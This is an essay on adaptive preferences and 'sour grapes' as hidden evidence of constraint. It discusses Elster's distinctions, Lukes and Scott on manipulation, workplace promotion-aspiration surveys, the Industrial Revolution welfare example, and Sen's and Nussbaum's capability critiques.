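# Adaptive preferences and sour grapes as evidence of hidden constraint

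## What are adaptive preferences, and why does contentment need explaining?

An adaptive preference is one shaped by the limits of what a person can get. The standard illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps at a bunch of grapes on a high vine, cannot reach it, and walks off saying the grapes are sour. In La Fontaine's seventeenth-century French version, the grapes look ripe, but the fox calls them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

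The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, turned the fable into an objection to utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the best policy is the one that does most for people's welfare. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the standard of justice if people tend to adjust their wants to what is possible. If the grapes were being shared out, a utilitarian of this kind would conclude that leaving the fox out does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so because he was convinced he would never get any, so the utilitarian would be justifying his exclusion by a distaste that the exclusion produced.

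Elster opened the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the same question in nearly the same words. He thought the problem affected every theory of justice based on what people want. An employer reading a staff survey, or a government asking its citizens how satisfied they are, also has to decide what a contented answer is evidence of.

### Wants and options

A preference is a person's own ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations". Because preferences are comparative, a person can be content with what she has and still prefer something else. A clerk can be quite happy in her job and still rank the manager's job above it. If she later stops ranking the manager's job higher, her preference has changed, but she may report the same job satisfaction as before.

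The feasible set is the set of options a person can obtain. Economists ordinarily treat it as separate from preferences. A person's preferences rank all options, feasible or not, and the person chooses the highest-ranked feasible one. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, an assessment of Elster's work, calls the theory built on this model the "thin" theory of rationality. A "broad" theory also covers whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. Adaptive preferences are a problem for the thin theory because the feasible set has helped to produce the ranking.

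Beyond that core, writers disagree about what the term requires. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, describes preferences that people hold only because better options are unavailable. Elster had a narrower idea, called sour grapes here, in which a person downgrades an unavailable option through a process they neither choose nor notice. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, observes that in one broad sense all preferences are adaptive, since everybody takes some account of what they can reasonably expect to get. Children who dream of being the world's best opera singer mostly grow into adults who want something else, and nobody finds this alarming. So the disagreement is about which adjustments deserve suspicion.

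In this report, a hidden constraint is a limit on someone's options that their reported satisfaction does not reveal. Adaptation can hide a constraint, but so can indifference. A fox that had never cared for grapes would be just as unable to reach them as the fox in the fable, and just as content, but his preferences would not have adapted.

### What people read into contentment

One of Elster's examples is a person who misses a coveted promotion and decides that the top job is not worth having anyway. Suppose a firm twice turns down an office worker for a manager's post. Five years later she says, sincerely, that she does not want the post and likes the job she has. Her employer might conclude that she is well off, that she is free, and that she consents to how the firm promotes people.

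Whether she is well off depends partly on what "well off" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, psychologists usually use "well-being" to mean positive feeling or satisfaction with life. In that sense, her contentment almost makes her well off by definition. It shows much less if pay, interesting work or a say in decisions matter in their own right. The economist Amartya Sen thought that what is practicable affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). If Sen is right, the worker's lack of pain is poor evidence that she has lost nothing.

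*The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of US troops, found that soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services where their chances of promotion were good. If contentment depended on how well placed people were, the soldiers with better chances should have been less frustrated. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotion bred excessive hopes. Elster suggested instead that where promotion was common and impersonal enough, soldiers began to want what their counterparts elsewhere had given up wanting, which he called a release from adaptive preferences. The finding by itself does not favour either explanation, but on both of them the more contented soldiers had worse prospects.

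The inference from contentment to freedom fails for a reason Isaiah Berlin gave in a passage that Elster quotes. If being free meant having one's desires satisfied, Berlin wrote, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". When the worker stops wanting the manager's post, she has one fewer frustrated desire, but the post is as far out of reach as before. Elster only partly agreed with Berlin, because he thought that people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have might properly count as free. But nothing in the worker's story suggests that she did this, and her employer cannot tell from the survey whether she did.

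Suppose the firm's managers notice that nobody in her grade complains about the promotion rules, and take the silence for consent. Steven Lukes, a theorist of power whom Elster also quotes, asked whether the supreme exercise of power was not to get other people to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster doubted that rulers can often do this on purpose. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he thought it more likely that subjects come to glorify their rulers unprompted, because permanent frustration is hard to live with. As Elster put it, the oppressed may invent the ideology that justifies their oppression without having invented the oppression. On both accounts, the employees approve of the rules only after the rules are in place and because of them, so their approval can hardly be what authorised the rules.

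These failures can occur separately. The worker might have been miserable as a manager, in which case she is better off where she is, even though she was not free to be anything else.

### Ways a want can come to match an option

The firm's refusals may not be the reason the worker no longer wants the post. A match between what someone wants and what they can get has at least six possible explanations, and she could give the same answers to a satisfaction survey whichever one is true.

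| Explanation | How she came not to want the post | Would she want it if the firm were willing to promote her? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | She never cared for managing people, and the firm happens not to want her as a manager | No |
| Choosing a situation that suits one | She disliked managing, so she picked a job with no ladder to climb | No |
| Learning | She stood in for a manager for three months and hated it | No |
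| Deliberate self-change | She saw that the post was out of reach and trained herself to care about other things | Probably |
| Manipulation | Her superiors talked her out of it because that suited them | Probably |
| Adaptation | The firm turned her down, and the wish faded without any decision on her part | Probably |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for hidden constraint, but it describes a situation nobody has observed. Her own testimony helps with some rows, because a woman who deliberately changed what she cares about can say so and explain why. But if her wish simply faded, she will sincerely say that the post was never very good.

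Surveys show how mixed the causes can be. *Women in the Workplace 2025* (LeanIn.Org and McKinsey & Company, 2025) surveyed 9,500 employees of American companies and found that 80% of the women and 86% of the men wanted promotion to the next level. The gap is new, since the figure in 2023 was 81% for both sexes (Fortune, 2025). Among senior women who did not want to advance, 11% saw no realistic path to promotion, against 3% of comparable men. These women seem to have adjusted to a closed option, but they knew it was closed, so they do not fit Elster's narrow case. In the same groups, 21% of the women and 11% of the men said that the people above them seemed burned out or unhappy, which is closer to learning. Almost a quarter of the uninterested women at entry and senior level said that personal obligations made extra work hard to take on, against 15% of the men, so for some of them the constraint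 was at home.

LeanIn.Org and McKinsey also found that the gap disappeared when women had the same support from sponsors, managers and senior colleagues as men did. The support may have made more women want to advance, or senior people may have preferred to sponsor colleagues who already wanted to rise, and one round of a survey cannot separate the two. Among employees over 40 who were still at entry level, 52% of women and 71% of men wanted to advance, whereas among those under 30 women were keener than men. This comparison is also weak evidence that opportunities shape what people want, because the older group consists of people who have not moved up, and many of the most ambitious women of their generation will have been promoted out of it.

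Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. *Gender Promotion Gaps* (Azmat, Cuñat and Henry, 2023) uses a representative survey of American lawyers who entered the profession in 2000 and answered questions in 2002, 2007 and 2012. Men and women started out much alike in law-school performance, the firms they joined, and their desire for power in the profession. But when asked six or seven years after the bar exam how strongly they aspired to become partners in their firms, 60% of the men and 32% of the women reported high aspirations, meaning a score of eight or more. This difference accounts for about half of the later gap in promotions. The published version, *Gender promotion gaps and career aspirations* (2025), keeps that estimate.

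Azmat and colleagues then looked for what had happened in between. A quarter of the young women had met with harassment or demeaning comments at work, compared with about 5% of the men, and lawyers with that experience aspired less to partnership afterwards. The targets did not differ beforehand from other lawyers in the traits the survey recorded, so the researchers treat the experience as bad luck in which colleagues a lawyer had. That makes a causal reading more plausible than it is for the corporate survey, but it is still an interpretation. The evidence that men and women began with similar ambitions comes from questions about power and about leaving the profession, so the fall in women's desire for partnership is partly inferred. The researchers also allow that an aspiration could be something that culture or peers instil, something a person chooses along with how hard to work, or a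 by-product of other things, such as an expectation of failure. They add that some women may lower their aspirations strategically because they expect a harder trade-off between career and family.

The harassed lawyers are hard to place in the table. A woman who learns in her first years what her colleagues are like has learned something true about what partnership with them would involve, so her case counts as learning. But she might well have wanted partnership without the harassment, which is not among her options. A constraint can shape what people want through what they learn about a bad option, so "she learned that she didn't want it" does not rule out a constraint.

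### Measuring the situation, and judging the want

One response is to stop relying on wants alone. A preference-based measure scores how well a person's situation serves their current wants, while an option-based measure scores what they could do or attain, whatever they now want. When the office worker's wish for promotion fades, her preference-based score goes up, or at least stops being low, but an option-based measure that counts the manager's post shows the same loss as before. Whether option-based measures are as safe as this example suggests depends on exactly what they count.

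Another response, calling the wants themselves irrational or defective, confuses two questions: whether a want is evidence that an option is closed, and whether anything is wrong with the want. Someone who turns down an open promotion on the advice of a horoscope has a badly founded want but no constraint. Conversely, a person can respond sensibly to a real limit, and several philosophers think this is common. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences which others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Patients tend to rate their own conditions as less bad than healthy people imagine them to be, and Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, argues that none of the main accounts of adaptive preference shows these patients to be irrational. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose book is reviewed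 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, wants oppressed people treated as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. Her defence of their reasoning assumes that their options are limited.

Knowing what a person wants will often not answer either question. Begon compares someone who enters a religious order and prefers an ascetic life with a woman in a patriarchal society who prefers to go without the same material comforts. Begon stipulates that the first person had alternatives, knew about them and was under no outside pressure. The woman's case may differ on these points, but neither person would mention them if asked only how satisfied they were.

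## How did Elster separate sour grapes from other changes of mind?

Begon's ascetic and the woman in the patriarchal society could give the same survey answers, because they differ in how they came to want so little. Elster built his account on such differences. He used "sour grapes" and "adaptive preference formation" for the same process, and in his 1982 chapter he distinguished it from its opposite and from five other processes that people easily confuse with it. He thought these distinctions mattered morally, since a theory of justice might reasonably give weight to a want or discount it depending on its origin.

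### Forbidden fruit

The opposite of sour grapes is wanting something because one can't have it, which Elster called counteradaptive preference formation. His example is a person who prefers whichever of London and Paris he isn't living in. Mongin objects that the example doesn't quite fit, because someone who can move freely between them has the same options in both, so his preference responds to where he is and not to what he can get. A man who wants to read a book only because the censor has banned it would be a closer counterpart to the fox.

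Wanting whatever one is short of can ruin a person. Elster borrowed an example of this from von Weizsäcker, and bread and wine are added here to make the figures easier to follow. A man has half a loaf and one and a half bottles. He is short of bread, so he accepts a swap that leaves him with three-quarters of a loaf and half a bottle. Now he is short of wine, so he swaps again, for a quarter of a loaf and three-quarters of a bottle. That leaves him short of bread, and he swaps for three-eighths of a loaf and a quarter of a bottle. He regards every swap as an improvement, but after three of them he has less bread and less wine than he started with.

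Even so, Elster found forbidden fruit less troubling for ethics than sour grapes. Someone who stops craving whatever he lacks gains both autonomy and welfare, whereas someone who stops thinking the grapes are sour may gain autonomy but become unhappier.

A closed option can set off either reaction, and the 1982 chapter gives no way to predict which. Elster later accepted this in *Alchemies of the Mind*, where he treated both as mechanisms that can explain a change of mind afterwards but cannot predict it. William Ian Miller, in the London Review of Books, describes the book as a return to *Sour Grapes* with the emotions added.

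### Learning

Farm work sometimes pays less than factory work for long periods, partly because farm labourers don't want to leave. A labourer may like being his own master, or things that are cheaper in the country. Economists would ordinarily conclude that moving him to the city makes him worse off. Sen had pointed out that his initial reluctance doesn't show he would go on disliking the city, since people's tastes in places and ways of life come largely from their past experience. If he would come to prefer the city, the move may be good for him.

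Elster asked why a farm labourer who moves to the city would come to prefer it. The labourer might have learned what city life is like, or he might have got used to it and resigned himself. To tell the two apart, Elster imagined sending him back to the farm. If the labourer had learned something, he should still prefer the city. If he had only got used to the city, he will get used to the farm in the same way, and his old preference will return. Elster knew that this test is imperfect. An addict's tastes also survive a change of surroundings, and a man who has learned one thing about the city may later learn another that changes his mind back.

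Utilitarians can easily account for learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives. A government could even let people try different ways of living before they commit to one, although Elster worried that people raised in the countryside every second year would end up better informed but with less character. Habituation is much harder for utilitarians. If the labourer comes to prefer whichever place he is in, then whether he is moved to the city or out of it, his preferences afterwards will justify the move. Elster thought that a utilitarian who accepted this would have no reason to consult preferences at all.

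### Precommitment

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Choosing a constraint like this is called precommitment. Elster had written an earlier book around the story, and in the preface to *Sour Grapes* he pairs that book, on how people sometimes choose their own constraints, with the new one, on how constraints can shape people's choices. Precommitment can produce the same match between wants and options as sour grapes does, but the want comes first and leads to the limit.

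Elster's example is marriage. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be sure that their love doesn't come from being unable to leave. He saw no way to guarantee both that couples stay together for the right reasons and that they don't part for the wrong ones.

He also saw a risk for the first kind of couple. They bound themselves out of love, but after twenty years their love may depend on the bond, so that their feelings would have changed if they had been free to leave. Mixed cases like this are probably common. Mongin describes a soldier who asks for a posting to the front, knowing that he will then have no choice but to be brave, and who may also be counting on the fighting to change what he cares about. Such a soldier resembles both Ulysses and the fox. So even when someone chose a constraint, it may since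 have shaped what they want.

### Can rulers make their subjects content on purpose?

In Elster's scheme, manipulation differs from sour grapes because other people shape someone's wants to suit their own interests, whereas the fox changes his own wants. Elster thought we could condemn manipulation outright as an attack on autonomy, but he doubted that it explains much of the contentment we find among the oppressed. This brought him into conflict with Lukes.

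Lukes's remark about the supreme exercise of power comes from *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He added that shaping people's desires doesn't require a Brave New World, since control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing can all do it. Elster found the passage ambiguous. Lukes might have meant either that rulers deliberately instil the wants that suit them, or that subjects have those wants because they are useful to rulers, whether or not anyone planned it.

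Elster cited Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world to argue against the idea of a deliberate plan. Some states of mind arise only as by-products of doing something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and a person who obeys the order "be spontaneous" isn't being spontaneous. Elster thought the devotion of subjects was another such state, which rulers can bring about by how they behave, but only if they are not trying to.

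Elster objected to the unplanned version because it explained the resignation of the poor by its usefulness to the rich without showing how that usefulness produced it. Biologists can explain an organ by its usefulness because natural selection connects the usefulness to the organ's existence. Brian Barry, reviewing *Sour Grapes* in the London Review of Books (1983), agreed, and called such explanations promissory notes until somebody supplies the causes. Eric Schliesser, reassessing the book thirty-five years after it appeared, finds this part of Elster's thinking less convincing. Frustrated subjects would be dangerous for their rulers, but Elster explained resignation by the subjects' own need for relief. This too explains a state of mind by its benefits, so he also needed a mechanism. He used the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people are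 driven to reduce the tension between clashing attitudes.

Lukes answered in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005). He saw no reason why people couldn't deliberately instil resignation, or a belief in norms that harm the believer, in others, though he agreed that anyone who alleges manipulation needs evidence of it. He also thought Elster had defined power too narrowly, because the powerful can shape what others want without intending to. He suggested that the missing feedback might exist in some societies, where contentment would persist partly because it is useful to rulers.

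Lukes's best support comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, and that they "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose". Girls learned from their earliest years that the ideal female character was submissive and lived for others. Mill also wrote that dependence reinforced this teaching, since a wife relied on her husband for every privilege and could reach most of the things people strive for only through him.

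If Mill was right, deliberate attempts to produce willing submission have succeeded on an enormous scale. Elster's comparison with sleep and spontaneity doesn't rule this out. The insomniac fails because he is working on his own mind and knows it, and the order to be spontaneous fails because the other person hears it as an order. A father who brings up his daughter to find obedience natural need not tell her what he is doing. Barry thought that Elster had overstated the point even for people who work on themselves. Tocqueville valued jury service for what it teaches jurors, and Elster claimed that jurors wouldn't learn this if they thought teaching them was the main purpose of the trial. Barry replied that jurors must take the verdict seriously, but that they can do so while believing that the trial is mainly meant to teach them. Mongin finds that Elster never settled whether people can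 ever reach states such as sleep or spontaneity by aiming at them.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the contrast between causes outside a person and causes inside. A ruler could close an option, without instilling any preference, and wait for his subjects to stop wanting it because they dislike frustration. Their change of heart would be sour grapes by Elster's definition, since it happened inside them and without their noticing, but the ruler would also have planned it.

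Both men assumed that quiet subjects have really changed their minds. Lukes reports that the political scientist James Scott argued that slaves, serfs and untouchables are mostly just pretending, like the wise Ethiopian peasant who bows deeply to the great lord and silently farts. Scott also thought that open coercion makes willing submission less likely, because people who obey under threat need no other reason to obey. This is a problem for Elster, who expected people with very few options to adapt most readily. Lukes calls Scott's hypothesis "by no means obviously true" and notes that Scott drew his evidence from societies where coercion was open and people had places to complain without being overheard. Lukes also asks about the peasants who weren't so wise. He thinks that pretence and real acceptance can coexist in a group, and even in one person.

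### Stoics and foxes

The Stoics advised people to stop wanting what they could not have, and Buddhist and Spinozist writers gave similar advice. A person who follows it may end up with the same wants as the fox. Elster called this deliberate change of wants character planning. A character planner notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change her wants. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. The fox acts on no such desire, and something more like a drive changes his wants "behind his back," as Elster put it. Elster thought that forbidden fruit showed the difference to be real, because nobody would choose to have wants that fade whenever they are close to being satisfied, so only a drive could explain them.

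Elster expected sour grapes and deliberate character planning to affect preferences differently. His example is a man in a less than perfect marriage. If his change of mind is sour grapes, he will dwell on the faults of the wise and beautiful women who turned him down, whereas if he is planning his character, he will cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Sour grapes usually lowers the value a person places on what he has lost, presumably because the loss is what hurts. Someone who thinks about the problem can see that valuing what remains more highly would do more good.

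Suppose the fox values grapes at 10 and can get only blackberries, which he values at 4. The difference of 6 frustrates him. If he marks the grapes down to 4, his frustration disappears, but his blackberries are still worth only 4 to him. If he could teach himself to love blackberries as much as he loved grapes, his frustration would also disappear, and he would have something worth 10. Elster concluded that this second approach, character planning, leaves people better off. Mongin notes that ordinary utility theory can't express this difference, because it has no absolute zero. It can show that the gap between grapes and blackberries has closed, but not which value changed. Brian Hill, in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, finds more generally that logicians' formal theories of preference change don't give a firm understanding of the phenomenon.

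Elster also expected sour grapes to overshoot. Again following Veyne, he held that it tends to leave people meeker than their situation requires. The drive behind it has no target, whereas a planner can aim for wants that match her possibilities exactly or exceed them by whatever margin suits her. Elster thought some margin was good for people, and quoted Leibniz's remark that a certain disquiet is essential to the happiness of created beings.

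Elster explained this overshooting partly by how people judge their chances. Drawing on Tocqueville, Merton and Veyne, he suggested that in a society where few people rise, everyone comes to believe that nobody does. If three farm boys in a hundred could become clerks but the whole village believes none can, the boys will adapt to fewer options than they have, and those three will stop wanting a job they could have had. Overshooting would then come partly from a false belief, which makes sour grapes harder to separate from factual errors than Elster's scheme implies. Mongin treats the claim about overshooting as a conjecture that observation could test, and notes that Elster offered no test. Mixed cases would make testing difficult, since a soldier who becomes too hardened to danger at the front may have gone there partly to harden himself.

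In the 1983 preface, Elster says the book partly corrects his earlier, "overly enthusiastic" use of the idea that people can choose their own character. The fewer people who can do this, the more of the contentment that looks Stoic will really be sour grapes.

### Wishful thinking

Elster distinguished sour grapes, which changes how a person values a situation, from wishful thinking, which changes what he believes about it. La Fontaine's fox is therefore a poor example of sour grapes, because he has changed his belief about the grapes, persuading himself that ripe ones are green. A fox with sour grapes in Elster's sense would see that the grapes were ripe but no longer care for ripe grapes.

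A man who fails to get a promotion he coveted may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. He may also reorganise his life to enjoy the leisure that a humbler job allows, which Elster counts as character planning. You can't always tell from a belief alone that it is wishful. Someone may expect a promotion because he badly wants it, but also have excellent reasons to expect it and turn out to be right. His thinking is still wishful if he would have expected the promotion without those reasons.

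Wishful thinking and adaptive preferences both make people feel better at first, but over a longer period they can have opposite effects. This is why Elster was interested in the frustrated soldiers of *The American Soldier*. Merton blamed the soldiers' excessive hopes, a kind of wishful thinking, so his explanation requires them to have overestimated their chances of promotion. Elster's explanation, release from adaptation, requires only that they came to want promotion more. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing both what the soldiers expected and how much they cared about promotion. Other writers have proposed that the soldiers' expectations were perfectly rational and that the frustration followed anyway.

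It matters to a utilitarian which of them is right. He might dismiss frustration that comes from a silly belief, because the soldier should have known better. But to dismiss frustration that comes from wanting more, he would have to give some wants less weight than others, and his original theory gives him no basis for doing so.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a good thing?

Elster's main argument against utilitarianism applies the same problem to a whole country. Historians had long disagreed about whether people in Britain became better off between 1750 and 1850, comparing wages, employment, sickness and death rates. Elster thought anyone asking about welfare also had to ask what people had come to want. Friedrich Engels had welcomed industrialisation even if it made workers poorer, because it roused them from what he saw as a vegetable existence.

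Elster imagined three societies. In x, industry has not yet arrived. In y, it has arrived in the way it actually did. In z, which nobody has reached, industrialisation has gone further and its benefits are larger or more widely shared. He supposed that moving from x to y changes what people want. He specified only which welfare totals are larger than others, and the following numbers are one illustration that meets his conditions.

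| Total welfare, judged by | x: before industry | y: industry as it came | z: industry with greater benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the wants people had before industry | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| the wants people had after industry | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Some utilitarians, called ordinal utilitarians, think that we can only rank situations and cannot say how much better one is than another. They cannot decide between x and y here, because x is better by the old wants and y is better by the new ones. Choosing between the two rankings would require some further fact, such as how strongly people felt, and ordinal utilitarians have ruled such facts out.

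A cardinal utilitarian believes that welfare comes in amounts we can add up. She judges each society by the wants people actually had there, so she compares 10 with 8. She must therefore say that industrialisation lowered welfare by 2 and that x was better, even though the people living in y would hate to go back, since by their present wants x is worth only 4. Elster has them say, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", though they would now be miserable without them. The utilitarian can't rely on the 12 in the last column, because it values z by the wants of people living in y, who might acquire new wants again if they ever reached z.

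Elster thought this verdict unacceptable. He assumed that people in x were content partly because their wants had shrunk to fit a narrow life, and that people in y were frustrated partly because their wants were no longer limited in this way. He considered the change from x to y a gain in autonomy, and he denied that a loss of welfare, however small, must always outweigh such a gain, however large. He wrote that we don't want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that we shouldn't want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting either. He thought a theory of justice should give us a decision in most important cases, and that its decisions shouldn't badly offend our moral judgement. In his view, ordinal utilitarianism fails the first requirement and cardinal utilitarianism fails the second.

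Elster claimed that more frustration than is best for happiness may be a good thing if people cannot have autonomy without it. He also believed that happiness itself needs a little frustration, but he did not rest his argument on that, since a utilitarian could agree and plan for the best amount. He did not think that piling up goods was the best life. He expected the pursuit of them to become a kind of addiction at some point, but he didn't think that people in the early stages of industrialisation had reached that point.

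Elster himself pointed out a gap in the argument. The new industrial population may have been frustrated because it expected too much, not because it wanted more. A utilitarian could then set the frustration aside as the result of a mistake. If people in y with realistic expectations would have had a total of 11 instead of 8, then y beats x, and the cardinal utilitarian can approve of the Industrial Revolution like everyone else. Elster doubted that anyone could neatly separate the two sources of frustration, because the belief that one will rise and the desire to rise strengthen each other. He replied to the utilitarian that our acceptance of a moral theory shouldn't depend on facts of this kind, and that even a realistic and modest chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied. But he admitted that he was not fully confident of either answer, and left readers to judge how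 serious the difficulty was.

His first answer seems to me stronger than he allowed, at least if the example is treated as openly hypothetical. A cardinal utilitarian is committed to preferring x in any world where the totals are 10 and 8, whatever happened in Britain.

Barry questioned the comparison itself, because hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences between the two dates we should consult. He imagines asking a man in 1850 whether he would rather be in the position of some Joe Higgins a century earlier. The man answers that he would find Higgins's life pretty tough, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Higgins. Barry thought we could sensibly ask instead whether Higgins was happier, but that an ordinal utilitarian could not use that question.

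He also thought that Elster had taken for granted one way of counting satisfied wants. A villager might have five wants, all met, while a factory worker has twelve, of which eight are met. The villager is better off if we count unmet wants (none against four), but the factory worker is better off if we count met wants (eight against five). On the second method, a growth in wants need not lower anyone's welfare, even when it brings frustration. Elster's totals are still possible on this method but less likely, and a utilitarian who uses it will less often have to regret that people came to want more.

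Mongin is uneasy about the numbers for societies that people have never seen. To produce the 7 and the 6 in the top row, villagers in 1750 would have to evaluate factories and railways. The cardinal utilitarian needs only the 10 and the 8, which describe how people viewed the lives they were leading. Mongin also notes that the old and new wants rank x and y in opposite orders, and that Elster elsewhere treats such a complete reversal as a sign that wants are not autonomous. By that test, the people in y have not clearly been released from adaptation and may have adapted again, to industry.

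Elster's example may also simplify the history. *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution* cites evidence that England was already unusually affluent before industrialisation, and suggests that this affluence changed people's attitudes to innovation and so helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. If so, some wants had begun to change before the factories came, and Elster was partly wrong to describe villagers as contented until industry changed what they wanted. Wider options could still have changed people's wants, but those options would have widened before industrialisation.

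### Why ethics needs history

Elster concluded that "ethics needs history". Two people may have the same wants and be equally satisfied, though only one of them has adapted. Even a perfect measure of pleasure might not distinguish them. A theory that looks only at present wants must treat them alike, which Elster thought was a mistake.

Elster thought we should ask how people came to have their wants, and he had precedents for this kind of inquiry. Robert Nozick had argued that we cannot tell whether a distribution of property is just without knowing how people came by it. Aristotle held that, before we blame a man who cannot now act otherwise, we should find out whether he was free at some earlier time.

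Other philosophers had proposed to correct wants without asking how those wants had formed. Sen had suggested taking account of people's preferences about their own preferences, which Elster thought useful for some purposes but not a general solution. Jürgen Habermas hoped that free public discussion would purge people's private wants until everyone agreed on the common good. Elster replied that people in a minority often conform simply because disagreement is uncomfortable, even when nobody pressures them. An agreement reached this way would resemble the fox's contentment, so we would need to know how the agreement came about too.

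Elster conceded that direct evidence of how a want was formed is usually unavailable. One substitute would be a record of a person's preferences over time, since someone whose rankings shift whenever her options do is probably adapting. Elster considered this and thought it would be crude, because a person may adapt at one time in her life and not at another.

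## What did Sen, Nussbaum and later capability theorists add?

A record of how someone's wants changed over time would be little help if her options had been narrow since birth. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he scorned them, a girl who has never met a woman who can read may never have wanted to read. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote mainly about people like her. They had a practical as well as a theoretical interest in how to work out what the poorest people in a country lack when those people say they are satisfied.

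### Why satisfaction understates deprivation

Economists have used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices reveal. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, argued that none of these is a good measure of how well someone lives. He accepted that happiness is worth having but denied that it is all that matters. He described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot, and asked whether we could possibly believe he was doing well. Happiness also doesn't show what people value, because someone can learn to be happy without a thing they still value.

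Desire is closer to valuing, because people usually desire what they value. But Sen thought that desiring also takes hope and some courage, which badly treated people often lack, and that the underdog copes by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Suppose a school gives its only scholarship to the child who wants it most. A lawyer's daughter says she will be heartbroken if she doesn't get it, while a farm labourer's daughter hardly lets herself think about it. The lawyer's daughter wins, although the other girl might value an education just as much if she could consider it without fear of disappointment. Sen thought such comparisons were biased against the poor, though he didn't object to comparing people's desires in itself. He saw the same bias in a 1944 health survey of widows near Calcutta.

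Choices partly reflect desires, so as measures of well-being, they share many of the same faults. People also choose for other reasons. A man may choose something for national glory or to benefit his great-aunt, and his choice is then weak evidence of his own well-being.

Sen's underdog may still value what he no longer dares to desire, whereas Elster's fox has stopped valuing grapes. Sen appealed to what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection". If he was right, a patient interviewer might discover the loss by asking people what they think is worth having, as opposed to what they want. The same question would not reveal a loss in someone who had changed in the way Elster described.

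### Jayamma and the fox

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, but Jayamma didn't complain or protest. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children on hers and did all the housework, and this didn't seem wrong to her either. She knew how things were, expected them to stay that way, and spent no energy being upset. But she wasn't meek about everything; Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity.

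The office worker had once wanted the manager's post, but Nussbaum mentions no time when Jayamma wanted equal pay. Jayamma had no frustrated desire to escape from, and she has no earlier ranking to compare with her present one. Elster's test of sending the farm labourer back to the farm wouldn't work for her because she has nowhere to go back to. Nussbaum thinks Sen's idea covers more than Elster's because it includes lifelong habituation, which she believes is involved in most of the interesting cases concerning women.

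It is less clear what Jayamma wanted. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes sour grapes from resignation. A resigned person still has the desire, but has learned that nothing she does will satisfy it, or has come to believe that her happiness gives nobody a reason to act. Breakey thinks that critics of adaptive preferences have often failed to distinguish such conditions. Jayamma may well have been resigned, since it is hard to believe that she would have refused a rise. Her silence is good evidence of what she thought worth demanding, but weaker evidence of what she would have liked. A survey that counted complaints would be misleading whether hers was a case of sour grapes or resignation.

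Some women whom Nussbaum met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh come closer to having had no want at all. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme to raise their awareness, they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were discontented before they got what they asked for, so this release from adaptation cannot have come only from wider options. They had also learned what they lacked and that they could demand it. Nussbaum is tentative about how they felt before the programme, saying only that they "apparently" felt no anger.

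Vasanti, another woman in the book, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She always thought the abuse was bad but regarded it as part of a woman's lot, so she needed to discover only that she had a right to something better. Nussbaum therefore distinguishes this discovery from the discovery that one's situation is bad, a distinction that Sen's analysis leaves implicit.

### Does adaptation need an outside standard?

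Ingrid Robeyns, in her chapter for LibreTexts, sorts these ideas by what they refer to. Elster described only a psychological process, so his account doesn't depend on whether the grapes were good for the fox. Sen described similar psychology, but used it to argue against measuring well-being by happiness or desire. Nussbaum, and later Serene Khader, also required that the preference conflict with something good for the person. Robeyns herself describes adaptation in general as judging one's situation to be better than it objectively is. That covers Jayamma, because it doesn't require an earlier desire, but we can apply it only if we have an independent way to judge her situation.

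Nussbaum argued that we need such a standard anyway. Like Begon's would-be opera singers, a short man who stops hoping to play professional basketball has adjusted to a limit and is probably better off for it. Elster had suggested that we could measure people's autonomy by how many things they want to do but are not free to do, since such wants show that necessity hasn't shaped them. By that test, a man who still longs to fly like a bird counts as more autonomous for it. Nussbaum would ask instead how far people want the things that human beings have a right to, which requires a theory of what those things are.

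Nussbaum's test identifies only the unjust limits people face. A short man cannot play professional basketball, just as Jayamma could not get equal pay, and his contentment hides that limit as well as hers did. Nussbaum's theory of justice explains why we should worry only about Jayamma's case.

### Looking at lives

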